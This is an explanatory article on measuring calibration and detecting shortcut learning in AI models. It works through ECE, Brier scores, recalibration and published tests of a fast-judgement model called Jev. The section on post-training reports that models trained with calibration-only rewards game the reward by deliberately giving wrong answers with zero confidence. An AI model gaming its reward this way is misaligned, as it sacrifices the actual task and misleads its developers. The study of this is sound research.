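# Calibrated Judgements and Shortcuts in Trained AI Models: How to Tell Them Apart

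## Fast judgements, calibration and shortcuts: what the terms mean

A trained AI model learns its behaviour from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that someone wrote down. Many trained models produce an answer in a single pass through the network, often with a number that expresses how likely the answer is to be right. They write no reasoning that a person could check. Anyone who relies on the answer therefore has to find out whether the number matches how often the model is right, and whether the answer rests on evidence that will still be relevant when the data change. Researchers call the first question calibration and study the second as shortcut learning, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

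### Fast judgements

A fast judgement is an answer, score or probability that a model gives without generating intermediate reasoning. The simplest case is an image classifier, which takes a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list, for example 0.83 for "harmless mole" and 0.17 for "melanoma".

A language model can also give a fast judgement, because before it writes anything, it computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. A tester can prompt the model with a question and lettered options, ask for the letter only, and read off the probabilities of A, B and C. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) did this with two openly available models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B, in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*. They kept the probabilities of the valid options and rescaled them to add up to one. The rescaling changed little,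 because the median share of probability on valid options was 0.997 for Qwen and 1.000 for Gemma.

Reward models return a score. Developers train them on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one, and then use the scores to steer the training of another model. A score of 3.2 means nothing by itself. In the usual design it is the difference between two scores that gives a probability:

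P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A difference of 2 thus corresponds to a probability of about 0.88 that people would prefer A, which may or may not match their actual choices.

The fourth case dates from September 2026, when the company TypeSafe AI released Jev and called it a "System One model", after the psychologists' name for fast, automatic thinking. The caller sends a state (a text or a structured record), a question about it and the permitted answers. The model returns a probability for each answer and no text. Rahimi, Alemohammad and colleagues (2026), in *System One Models for Wireless Decision-Making*, write this as p(Y | s, q, A): the probability of each answer Y, given the state s, the question q and the answer set A. Because the question and answers are part of the input, rather than built in as in an ordinary classifier, the same model can take on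 a new task without retraining, although its accuracy on that task is unknown until tested. Jev accepts three types of question: a choice among up to 255 options, a position on a scale of 2 to 10 described levels, and a yes/no question. Open models with the same interface appeared at about the same time, and Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *TypedBench*, compared several of them with Jev.

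The company behind Jev itself claims that the model's probabilities are calibrated for every answer, and describes a training method aimed at this, Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions (Almeida, 2026, *Introducing System One Models and Jev*). The interface guarantees that the probabilities add up to one, but not that they are calibrated. Rahimi and colleagues point out that numbers that add up to one form a valid probability distribution but can still be far from how often the answers are right.

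### Calibration, accuracy and error ranking

A model is calibrated on a stated body of data when, for every level of confidence p,

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

In a calibrated model, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level of confidence. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), an average gap between confidence and accuracy that is ideally zero. Confidence here means the probability the model gives its top-ranked answer. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026) contrasts this with an older, stricter notion of calibration, in which any event given probability p should occur with frequency p, including the options the model did not pick. Software that weighs all the options against each other needs calibration in this stricter sense.

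The words "on a stated body of data" matter because a model's calibration can change with the data. Deußer and colleagues pooled 279,925 of Jev's answers to choice questions from 22 public datasets and found an ECE of 0.028, which is low. Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets, meaning that its average confidence exceeded its accuracy. Sharma and colleagues tested the same version, 1.13.0, on freshly generated support tickets and phishing emails, and found it underconfident on every question in their main calibration test. The two results are compatible because they come from different data, so the statement "Jev is calibrated" is incomplete unless it specifies the data.

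Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, which is different from calibration. If half of a set of statements are true, a model that answers "true" every time with 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help anyone tell the true statements from the false ones. The opposite failure, poor calibration, is more common in practice. In tests by Deußer and colleagues, Gemma's average confidence on choice questions was 93.6%, but it got only 72.8% of them right.

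Error ranking is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whether or not the confidence values are accurate as probabilities. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and reports 70% confidence in every answer. It is calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to pick out the 30 wrong answers. Another model reports 60% confidence in its 70 right answers and 55% in its 30 wrong ones. It is poorly calibrated, but checking every answer below 58% would catch all its mistakes.

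Jev leaned towards this second pattern in the tests by Sharma and colleagues. It was underconfident throughout, but it still ranked its own errors at least as well as any rival on every question in the main test. Sharma and colleagues also cite a comparison of 80 language models by Tao and colleagues (2025), in which good calibration did not imply good error ranking. In the launch post, Almeida blurs the distinction by saying that "calibrated" means higher confidence goes with higher accuracy, which describes error ranking.

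Which property matters depends on the use. A company that wants to pass doubtful cases to a person needs good ranking. Deußer and colleagues found that Jev's accuracy on a set of bank customers' queries with 77 possible categories rose from 79.7% to 96.3% when they kept only the more confident half of its answers. The probability itself needs to be accurate if a company multiplies it by the cost of a mistake.

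### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

A feature is any property of the input, such as the colour of a pixel or the tone of a letter. A core feature has a relation to the right answer that holds wherever the model will be used. A spurious feature correlates with the right answer in some data but not in all the data that matter. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature.

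*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) explains the terms with photographs of birds that a model must sort into waterbirds and landbirds. The shape of the bird is the core feature. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so the background also predicts the label, but a model that relies on it will misclassify a landbird on a beach. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. If the model had to name the habitat instead, the background would be the core feature and the bird would be spurious.

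Their own definition depends on which features the task is meant to use, whereas the definition above depends on whether the relation continues to hold. An outsider can test the latter more easily. It also fits the explanation of the word "spurious" in *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which is that such features tend to change when real-world data shift. The two definitions pick out the same features in most cases.

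A correlation can be perfect and still be spurious. Steinmann and colleagues imagine a collection in which every waterbird picture contains a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does. The signature is a dataset artefact, meaning a trace of how the dataset was made that reveals the label. Waterbirds tend to live near water, so water backgrounds will more or less persist in the next collection, but the signature will probably be gone. Such artefacts also occur in serious applications. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that image models for pneumonia relied on metal tokens visible in chest X-rays from different hospitals rather than on signs of the disease.

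Ordinary training does little to prevent this. It adjusts the model until its answers match the labels, and the labels contain no information about how to reach those answers. If the background is easier to pick up or less noisy than the shape of a bill, the model tends to use the background.

Many researchers call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited around Germany in the early 1900s. People asked Hans to do sums, and he tapped out the answers with a hoof. In 1904 a commission of thirteen, including a vet, a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo, looked for trickery and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then changed the conditions one at a time. He sent the spectators away, brought in other questioners, used blinders to control whether Hans could see the questioner, and varied whether the questioner knew the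 answer.

Hans could answer questions from strangers, so von Osten was not cheating. But Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. He also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Pfungst then watched the questioners and saw that they grew tense as the taps approached the correct number and relaxed at the last tap without noticing it. Hans took this relaxation as the signal to stop. At the exhibitions the questioner usually knew the answer and stood in plain view, so the cue worked there. Some critics have objected that Pfungst's work was incomplete because he did not get Hans to answer wrongly by deliberately giving the cue at the wrong moment.

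### Four combinations

Calibration concerns the confidence a model assigns to an answer, while the distinction between core and spurious features concerns what the answer is based on. Knowing whether a model is calibrated doesn't tell us which kind of feature it relies on, or vice versa.

| | Rests on a core feature | Rests on a spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| **Calibrated** | A bird classifier that uses bill and feet, and gives lower confidence when the photograph is blurred | A bird classifier that uses the background, on photographs from the same source as its training data |
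| **Not calibrated** | Jev on the priority of support tickets, where it mostly follows the stated rule and gives its answers too little probability | A pneumonia classifier that uses metal tokens, at a new hospital where the tokens do not go with the disease |

Comparing confidence with accuracy on photographs from the original source cannot distinguish the two calibrated bird classifiers. Water appears with waterbirds at a steady rate in those photographs, and the confidence of a classifier that relies on water can match that rate. The difference appears only on other photographs. The pneumonia classifier may also have been calibrated at first, at the hospitals that supplied its training data, and it can end up in the bottom row without changing.

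It is often hard to tell which cell a real model belongs in. Deußer and colleagues measured an ECE of only 0.025 for Jev on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions in English. Jev did better on the questions that need calculation (94.3%) than on the rest (91.3%), although it produces no working and TypeSafe lists arithmetic among its weaknesses. Both open models did worse on the calculation questions, as did Jev itself on a comparable set of Chinese exams. Deußer and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that Jev's training data included MMLU questions, but they cannot confirm this without access to the data. If they are right, Jev's good calibration on MMLU is partly a result of familiarity and is weak evidence of how well calibrated it is on new calculations.

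The ticket case has better evidence behind it, because Sharma and colleagues generated the tickets from an explicit rule and so knew what the answer should depend on. The rule for priority has three terms, and Jev's answers mostly followed it. Jev was well ahead of the other typed models, all its errors were off by one level, and it correctly adjusted for an angry customer and for the customer's service tier. However, its accuracy varied over a range of 24 points when the same rule was worded differently. Its confidence also did not reliably reflect the evidence. When the testers removed the line giving the customer's tier, two priority levels fitted equally well, but Jev still put an average of 0.89 on its top level instead of about 0.5.

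### When people can trust their own quick judgements

Psychologists faced a similar question about when to trust the intuition of human experts. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the errors of intuition, and Gary Klein had spent much of his studying the skill of people such as fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must offer regular cues, meaning identifiable signs with a stable relation to what happens next, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Both conditions hold for an experienced nurse who senses that a newborn has an infection before the blood test shows it. Someone who picks individual stocks lacks regular cues, because the price already reflects whatever public information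 could have served as one. The expert's confidence is not among the conditions because, they argue, people have no inner sign that separates a sound intuition from a faulty one.

Part of this carries over to trained models. No amount of training will produce good judgement if the input lacks core features. Both experts and models can also learn misleading regularities. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of a physician who predicted which patients on his ward would develop typhoid, and confirmed each hunch by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands. His predictions came true because he was spreading the disease. An artefact in a dataset likewise confirms the wrong rule repeatedly, though the model does not cause the outcome. Kahneman and Klein also stress that an expert may be skilled at one task and poor at a closely related one. Similarly, Jev answered 97.2% of one set of reading questions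 correctly in English and 37.4% in Nigerian Fulfulde, according to Deußer and colleagues.

The comparison does not hold for feedback. Kahneman and Klein expect people to find simple, valid cues where they exist, given enough practice and rapid feedback. A model in training gets immediate, unambiguous feedback on every labelled example and can still learn to rely on the background, because predictions based on the water can match the label as well as predictions based on the bird. A model can therefore learn a shortcut even when both conditions are met, valid cues and enough practice with feedback.

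Models also differ from human experts in that their confidence can be checked on far more cases. Nobody can compare an expert's feelings of certainty with outcomes in hundreds of thousands of cases, but Deußer and colleagues sent Jev 346,009 requests for less than ten dollars. A model's confidence is therefore worth measuring if the cases measured resemble the cases to come, even though a person's confidence is mostly worth ignoring.

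Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies comparing clinical judgement with mechanical prediction. The algorithm did better in 63 studies and the human in 8, with no difference in the rest. They attribute much of the algorithms' advantage to consistency, because an algorithm picks up weak cues and applies them every time. It will apply a spurious cue just as consistently. One of their conditions for using an algorithm is that changing circumstances are unlikely to make it obsolete, and they want people to keep monitoring its performance and the circumstances after it is in use.

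## Measuring calibration on data like the training data

The simplest calibration test uses labelled cases from the same source as the training data. This test can't reveal a shortcut, as in the example of the two calibrated bird classifiers. It is still the natural test to start with, because if a model's probabilities are wrong under familiar conditions, there is no reason to expect them to be better elsewhere.

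### From labelled cases to a calibration error

The tester needs cases with known answers that the model did not see in training, usually ones held out from the training data. If the developer keeps the training data secret, newly written cases are safer than public ones. The wording of the question should stay fixed once the test begins, because trying many wordings and keeping the best result makes the model look better calibrated than it is. Deußer and colleagues wrote one template for each dataset, tried it on 20 examples from a training or validation split, then froze it.

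The labels need checking too. If 5% of them are wrong, a model that is always right and reports 99% confidence will seem to be right only 95% of the time, and so look overconfident.

For each case, the tester records the confidence of the top answer and whether the answer was right. The next step is to sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, commonly 10 or 15 of equal width, and to plot the accuracy in each bin against the average confidence. This plot is a reliability diagram. The points of a calibrated model lie near the diagonal, those of an overconfident model below it and those of an underconfident model above it. The ECE condenses the diagram into one number:

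ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions. It gives 60 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers with confidence 0.6, of which 26 are right.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

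The ECE is 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08. The model is overconfident in the upper group and underconfident in the lower one.

### How much of the error is chance

Even a perfectly calibrated model would rarely get exactly 54 of 60 answers right at 0.9 confidence. Because the ECE adds up absolute gaps, these chance deviations never cancel, and the ECE of a finite sample is above zero on average. The null ECE measures this effect. To compute it, the tester keeps the model's confidences but replaces each real result with a random one that is "right" with probability equal to the confidence, then repeats this many times and averages the ECEs. Sharma and colleagues use 200 repetitions.

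In the example, a short calculation is enough to estimate the null ECE. The average gap due to chance in a bin is roughly 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the confidence and n the number of answers. This is 0.031 for the upper group and 0.062 for the lower one. Weighting each by its group's share of the answers gives a null ECE of 0.6 × 0.031 + 0.4 × 0.062, or about 0.04.

The measured ECE of 0.08 is therefore about twice the average that chance alone would produce. This is weak evidence of miscalibration, because a perfectly calibrated model with these confidences would reach 0.08 or more in about one sample out of ten. With 1,000 answers in the same proportions, the average ECE from chance alone would fall to about 0.014, and chance could no longer explain an ECE of 0.08.

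The null ECE also depends on the confidences, because chance adds little error when they are near 0 or 1. In samples of 500 answers, Sharma and colleagues found null values from 0.002, where the model was nearly certain, to 0.049, where it spread its probability over several levels. A raw ECE of 0.04 can therefore reflect serious miscalibration on one question but only chance on another.

### What bins hide

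The number of bins affects the ECE. If the tester puts all 100 answers from the example into one bin, the average confidence is 0.78, the accuracy is 0.74 and the ECE drops to 0.04, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel. This can happen unnoticed inside any bin. For example, a bin at 0.8 looks perfectly calibrated if 100% of one half of its answers and 60% of the other half are right. Narrower bins reduce this problem but contain fewer answers, which raises the null ECE.

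The ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) therefore report a second figure in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, which would be 0.06 in the example. They also point out that the ECE can fall because a model becomes more accurate, with no change in how it expresses confidence.

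The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and the example scores 0.194. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

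Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so it measures miscalibration. Resolution is the average squared distance between the accuracy at each confidence level and the overall accuracy, and it grows when confidence separates easy cases from hard ones. Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy. (The split is exact if all answers in a group have the same confidence, and approximate for wider bins.) For the example:

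0.194 = 0.0070 − 0.0054 + 0.1924

A model that reported 74% for every answer would have no miscalibration and no resolution, and would score 0.1924. The confidences in the example score slightly worse, although they contain some information about which answers are right. Correcting them to 0.80 and 0.65 would improve the score to 0.187. The ECE alone would not have shown how small that improvement would be.

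### Recalibration on one half, testing on the other

Temperature scaling is the most common correction. A model usually computes a raw score z for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number T first:

p(option i) = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

If the model returns only probabilities, their logarithms can serve as the scores. A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together and so corrects overconfidence, and a T below 1 does the opposite. The tester chooses the T that maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the correct answers' probabilities. Changing T does not reorder the options, so accuracy stays the same.

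In the example, the best T is about 1.5, which reduces the ECE to 0.04. It lowers a confidence of 0.9 to 0.81, which nearly closes the gap in the upper group. But it also lowers 0.6 to 0.57, which widens the gap in the lower group from 0.05 to 0.08, because a single temperature cannot make some answers more confident and others less so.

A more flexible method could replace 0.9 with 0.80 and 0.6 with 0.65, which would bring the ECE on these 100 answers to zero. That wouldn't show that the method works on new answers, because the correction came from these same ones. The tester therefore fits the correction on one half of the cases and reports the ECE and its null value on the other half. The fit fails if every answer in the first half is right, because the best T then shrinks towards zero and gives every answer 100% confidence.

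### Three ways to get a confidence from a language model

A language model's confidence can be measured from the probabilities it assigns to the answer options, from a number it states, or from how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. These methods can give different results, so a calibration figure applies to a model measured with a particular method.

Reading option probabilities takes one pass through the network, but the provider has to make them available. They suit fast judgements but work badly after written reasoning, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer by then. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) read the probability of the final answer from a model that reasons first, and on one dataset they measured an ECE of 0.36 at an accuracy of 63%. The same probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any other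 method they tried on that dataset, so they are a candidate for recalibration.

Stated confidence works with any model that writes text, but it is coarse. When Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B to write probabilities for 960 yes/no questions, it used only eight different values, and 0.95 and 0.05 made up 70% of its answers. A reliability diagram of such answers has few points, and most of the answers fall on two of them.

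With repeated sampling, the tester asks the same question perhaps 20 times with some randomness and uses the share of the most common answer as the confidence. This takes 20 times as much computation as asking once, and if the answers are free text, someone must first decide which ones mean the same thing. A model that makes the same mistake every time also gets a confidence of 100%. If the model replies with a single letter and no reasoning, sampling is pointless when the option probabilities are available, because the shares only approximate them.

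### What post-training does to calibration

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adapt it in a second stage called post-training, which often includes reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, and training makes rewarded answers more likely.

Papers from 2022 and 2023 shaped the common view of how training affects calibration. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had models judge an answer "true" or "false", used the probability of that judgement as the model's confidence, and concluded in their title that language models "(mostly) know what they know". Researchers often cite OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) for the finding that reinforcement learning worsens calibration. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that after training on human feedback, a model's stated confidence was better calibrated than its answer probabilities. These results come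 from models that are now several generations old.

More recent experiments use training that gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it doesn't penalize guessing or reward caution. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way and tracked its calibration on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the part of its calibration error due to overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

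In experiments by Damani and colleagues, correctness-only training improved calibration, as measured by ECE, on data like the training data and worsened it only on other datasets, although they report that "ordinary RL hurts calibration". They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs in two thirds of the cases. On new questions of this kind, the ECE of the stated confidence fell from 0.53 before training to 0.37 after it, as accuracy rose from 40% to 63% and closed part of the gap between confidence and accuracy. A model with 63% accuracy would also get an ECE of 0.37 by claiming 100% confidence every time, and the trained model's confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

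Damani and colleagues then added a penalty for wrong confidence. The model states a confidence q along with its answer, and receives

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. The second term is the Brier score of a single answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². Honest confidence therefore pays best, and so does choosing the answer most likely to be right, because p² grows with p. With this reward the ECE on the same task fell to 0.03 at an accuracy of 62.1%. On mathematics problems it was 0.10, against 0.26 with the ordinary reward. A separate classifier, trained afterwards to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right, came close on the first task (0.07) and matched the new reward on mathematics, so a developer who cannot retrain the model has an alternative. It requires running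 a second large model.

Without the first of the two terms, a model that reports its confidence honestly has an expected reward of −p(1 − p), which is highest when the model is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. The model can then earn a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with confidence 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed this in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, where they trained three small models with various rewards. Accuracy fell to almost zero under rewards for calibration alone.

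With the penalty doubled, deliberately wrong answers increase the model's reward only when its chance of being right is below one half. On a version of the two-paragraph questions, this reward cut a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about 16% on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, and some replies were just "Unknown" with confidence 0. The same reward did almost no harm on a set of easier mathematics problems, so testing only on easy problems can miss a flawed reward. The original balance resisted the problem throughout.

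*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) weights correctness by an adjustable α and calibration by 1 − α in the reward, and shows that for any α below 1, the model does best by stating its true accuracy as its confidence. Tan and colleagues' condition also requires α to be at least one half, because otherwise the model can get a higher reward by answering wrongly on purpose. The guide adds that the reward encourages calibration but doesn't guarantee it, because limited data and imperfect training can still leave the model miscalibrated. The developer therefore has to check calibration on held-out cases.

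Researchers disagree about how much this training reduces accuracy. Damani and colleagues found a loss of at most one percentage point on the tasks they trained for, while Tan and colleagues found losses of 1.4 to 2.1 points on harder mathematics. Ma and colleagues found a noticeable loss, which they attribute to a conflict between improving accuracy and improving calibration. In an overconfident model whose more confident answers are more often right, a step that raises accuracy also tends to raise confidence, while a step that improves calibration lowers it. This is consistent with the proof by Damani and colleagues, which describes the best possible end state rather than the path towards it.

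Ma and colleagues avoid the conflict by rewarding the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, and by comparing the confidence partly with the share of correct answers among several attempts at the same question. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, their model was 4.3% more accurate than one trained with the combined reward, and its ECE was 0.128, down from 0.435 before training. A more recent method, *RL-ARC* (2026), has the model state how confident it is in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

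All of these models write out reasoning before they answer, so the results are indirect evidence about fast judgements. Damani and colleagues tested their model without the written passage in which it weighs its uncertainty, and the ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. That is still far below 0.37, but the model still reasoned about the question. TypeSafe has not published the reward it used to train Jev, so only tests of the finished model can show how well that training worked.

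### Jev on 37 public datasets

The evaluation by Deußer and colleagues is the broadest of these tests. Nobody outside TypeSafe knows which of the 37 datasets resemble Jev's training data, so the results may mix data that resembles it with data that doesn't. The pooled ECE of 0.028 on choice questions is certainly too large to be noise, since the null ECE is below 0.003 with 279,925 answers and 15 bins. But three large datasets supply 63% of those answers. When every dataset counts equally, the average ECE is 0.061. Eleven of the 22 datasets are at or below 0.03, while a set of short messages labelled by emotion reaches 0.279. Label errors may explain part of that, because the labels come from hashtags. ECE was generally highest where accuracy was lowest.

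Results differed for yes/no questions. On eight datasets with one yes/no question per case, Jev's probabilities for "yes" were slightly too low, averaging 0.465 when "yes" was correct in 51.8% of cases, and the ECE was 0.052. On datasets with one yes/no question for each of many possible labels, they were too high, averaging 0.209 when only 4.1% of the labels applied, and the ECE was 0.168. Jev answers each question in isolation, so it can't take into account, for example, that only one or two of 28 emotions usually apply to a message. A correction fitted to one of these formats would worsen calibration on another.

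Poor calibration did less damage where the ranking was good. In a dataset of terms-of-service clauses, Jev separated fair from unfair ones almost perfectly, but its probabilities were too high for the usual cut-off of 0.5. When Deußer and colleagues used 1,000 training examples to choose new cut-offs, the F1 score, which combines missed clauses and false alarms into one figure between 0 and 1, rose from 0.50 to 0.75. A new cut-off didn't help with clauses that may be void under German law, because Jev ranked those clauses poorly.

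Jev is sold on its calibration, but it was on average about as well calibrated as the open model Qwen3.8-27B. Over the 33 datasets with a choice or yes/no question, Jev's mean ECE was 0.074 and Qwen's was 0.075, while Gemma-4-E4B's was 0.184. Qwen's figure comes from ordinary option probabilities. Qwen and Gemma are both instruction-tuned, so post-training does not always ruin option probabilities. Jev did better than Qwen when all choice answers were pooled (0.028 against 0.063), mainly because of large multilingual datasets. Results on the smallest datasets should be read with caution because Deußer and colleagues give no null ECE for them. For a set of 116 possible attacks on AI systems, where Jev's ECE was 0.236, the null value could be around 0.1.

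### Questions with a known probability

Ordinary test data show whether an answer was right, but not how probable it was beforehand. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* introduces a dataset, Sys1Cal-v1, in which the true probability is known because the question contains it. For example, if a collection has 800 objects called zors and 200 called nifs, a randomly drawn object has a 0.8 probability of being a zor. The dataset has 92 such problems in 365 versions, ranging from stated probabilities to repeated Bayesian updates. Researchers can compare each answer directly with the true probability, without grouping answers into bins where opposite errors could cancel.

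The measure is the overlap with the truth, 1 − |stated probability − true probability|, after averaging ten calls per item. Jev's mean overlap was 0.918 for yes/no questions, 0.886 when it rated the truth of a statement on ten levels, and 0.764 when the same questions came as a choice between "True" and "False". Always answering 0.5 would score 0.75 on problems whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the choice format, Jev tended to give "True" a very high probability once the true probability passed one half.

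The paper proposes an explanation. Jev may internally divide its probability among true, false and uncertain. The choice format has no place for "uncertain", so that share disappears and the other two grow until they add up to one:

P(True) as reported = T / (1 − U)

where T and U are the hidden shares for "true" and "uncertain". With T = 0.40 and U = 0.37, Jev would report 0.63, and software that acts on anything above one half would make the wrong decision. Jev's answers on the ten-level scale stand in for T, and a fitted curve supplies U. Reversing the formula raises the mean overlap of the choice answers from 0.764 to 0.880.

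This is a hypothesis, and the paper says that the results do not prove a hidden third value. The curve was fitted to the same problems used to measure the improvement, and the paper describes no held-out half. A flexible curve can also correct a distortion without identifying its cause. The paper also gives a higher mean of 0.931, but on a more lenient measure that counts any true probability between T and T + U as a full match, and that interval is 0.29 wide on average. The formats also differed in wording, which could account for part of the gap, and Sharma and colleagues found nearly equal probabilities when they turned a yes/no question about angry customers into a choice. A more direct test would offer Jev "cannot be determined" as a third option and check whether that option receives the predicted share.

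### Do the probabilities obey the axioms?

The probabilities a model gives to related claims must be consistent with each other, and this can be checked without labelled answers. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that puts the probability that a claim has support at 0.7 and the probability that it has none at 0.6. The two should sum to 1, so at least one is wrong. Someone who took both as fair prices would pay 1.30 for two bets, exactly one of which pays out 1, and would lose 0.30 whatever happened.

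Li and colleagues asked Jev about 160 texts, each with exactly one correct label out of three. For example, a conclusion might follow from a passage, contradict it or do neither. For each label, they asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply and whether one of the other two applied. Finally, they asked which of the three applied. Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation should sum to one, but across the 480 pairs the sum was off by 0.064 on average. The slight variation in Jev's answers to identical requests would explain a difference of only 0.013.

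Qwen3.8-27B did worse than Jev, missing by 0.293 with its option probabilities and by 0.122 with its stated probabilities. The option probabilities were too low on average and rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs, whereas the stated probabilities were too high. Qwen still did worse when Li and colleagues compared only pairs in which the two models gave similar probabilities to the statement, so more extreme answers don't fully explain Jev's advantage.

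Jev's errors were larger with three labels. Its separate yes/no probabilities for them added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than one for 159 of the 160 texts. The average probability was 0.38, although only one statement in three is true on average. This is also a calibration error, in the same direction as the excess of "yes" that Deußer and colleagues found on datasets with many labels. A test with only choice questions would miss it, because their probabilities always add up to one. For the same label, the yes/no and choice probabilities differed by 0.09 on average. Software should therefore not compare probabilities from different question formats, or treat a series of yes/no answers as a distribution.

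Most of the inconsistency occurred where Jev was unsure. The average miss was 0.142 for statements with probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.018 for those below 0.1 or above 0.9. Some of the inconsistency may come from wording rather than logic, since two phrasings of the same negation ("not this label" and "one of the other two") differed by 0.060. The test covers only two kinds of English text. A model could also pass it without being calibrated, since giving 0.9 to a false statement and 0.1 to its negation is perfectly consistent.

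## Checking calibration and accuracy by group and by site

A model that relies on a shortcut can pass a calibration test on familiar data. To find shortcuts, a tester therefore has to divide the data by source or by some property of the cases and check each part separately. A made-up example with two hospitals shows why.

### A shortcut that passes the calibration test

A model must decide from an X-ray whether a patient has a disease, and half of the patients have it. The core feature is a shadow on the lung, which points to the right answer for 80% of patients at every hospital. Each X-ray also has a mark that shows which scanner took it. The hospital that supplied the training data sends most of its sick patients to one scanner, so the mark there points to the right answer 95% of the time. A new hospital sends patients to whichever scanner is free, so the mark there points to the right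 answer 50% of the time. Among patients with the same disease status, the shadow and the mark are independent.

A model that uses only the shadow gives a probability of 0.80, and a model that uses only the mark gives 0.95. A model that uses both has to combine the odds, which are 0.8/0.2 = 4 for the shadow and 0.95/0.05 = 19 for the mark. When the two agree, the combined odds are 4 × 19 = 76 to 1, a probability of 0.987. When they conflict, the odds favor the mark by 19/4 = 4.75 to 1, a probability of 0.826.

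| Model | Confidence | Right at the training hospital | Right at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow only | 0.80 | 80% | 80% |
| Mark only | 0.95 | 95% | 50% |
| Both, when they agree | 0.987 | 98.7% | 80% |
| Both, when they conflict | 0.826 | 82.6% | 20% |

All three models have an ECE of zero at the training hospital. The models that use the shortcut have better Brier scores there, with 0.0475 for the mark-only model and 0.043 for the model that uses both the mark and the shadow, compared with 0.16 for the shadow-only model. A developer who picks the model with the best score will pick one that is right half the time at the new hospital.

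Adding data from the new hospital doesn't help if the tester pools it with the rest. Suppose 90% of the pooled cases come from the training hospital, where the mark is right 95% of the time, and the other 10% come from the new hospital, where it is right 50% of the time. The mark is then right in 90.5% of the pool, so a mark-only model trained on the pool would give its answers a confidence of 0.905 and be perfectly calibrated on it. It would still have a better Brier score than the shadow-only model. A separate reliability diagram for each hospital would show the difference in accuracy between answers with the same confidence.

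### Do better-calibrated language models use more shortcuts?

The example shows that a model can rely on a shortcut and still be well calibrated. In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) go further and claim that better-calibrated language models tend to rely more on shortcuts. They trained five models (BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, DeBERTa and BART, all small by current standards) on eight text classification tasks, including film reviews, news topics, hate speech and irony.

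To detect shortcuts, they first find the three words with the most influence on each answer. They then score how strongly each word goes with each label in the dataset:

LMI(word, label) = p(word, label) × log( p(label | word) / p(label) )

An answer counts as shortcut-based if its influential words are also among the top 5% of words for the predicted label. By this measure, 51% to 97% of the answers were shortcut-based, depending on the model and task.

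The measure doesn't separate spurious features from core ones. In the review "This is awesome!", it counts both the exclamation mark and the word "awesome" as shortcuts, although "awesome" is a good reason to call a review positive. Bihani and Rayz acknowledge that words such as "President" and "Minister" can be genuine signs of world news. Data from another source would show which of these words stop predicting the label, but their comparison doesn't include any.

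The published figures also support the claim less clearly than the text suggests. On news topics, all five models have an ECE of 0.01, so the figures show no differences to explain. Models with more shortcut-based answers tend to have a lower ECE on three of the other seven tasks, as claimed, but a higher ECE on the remaining four. With five models per task, these results are not strong evidence in either direction.

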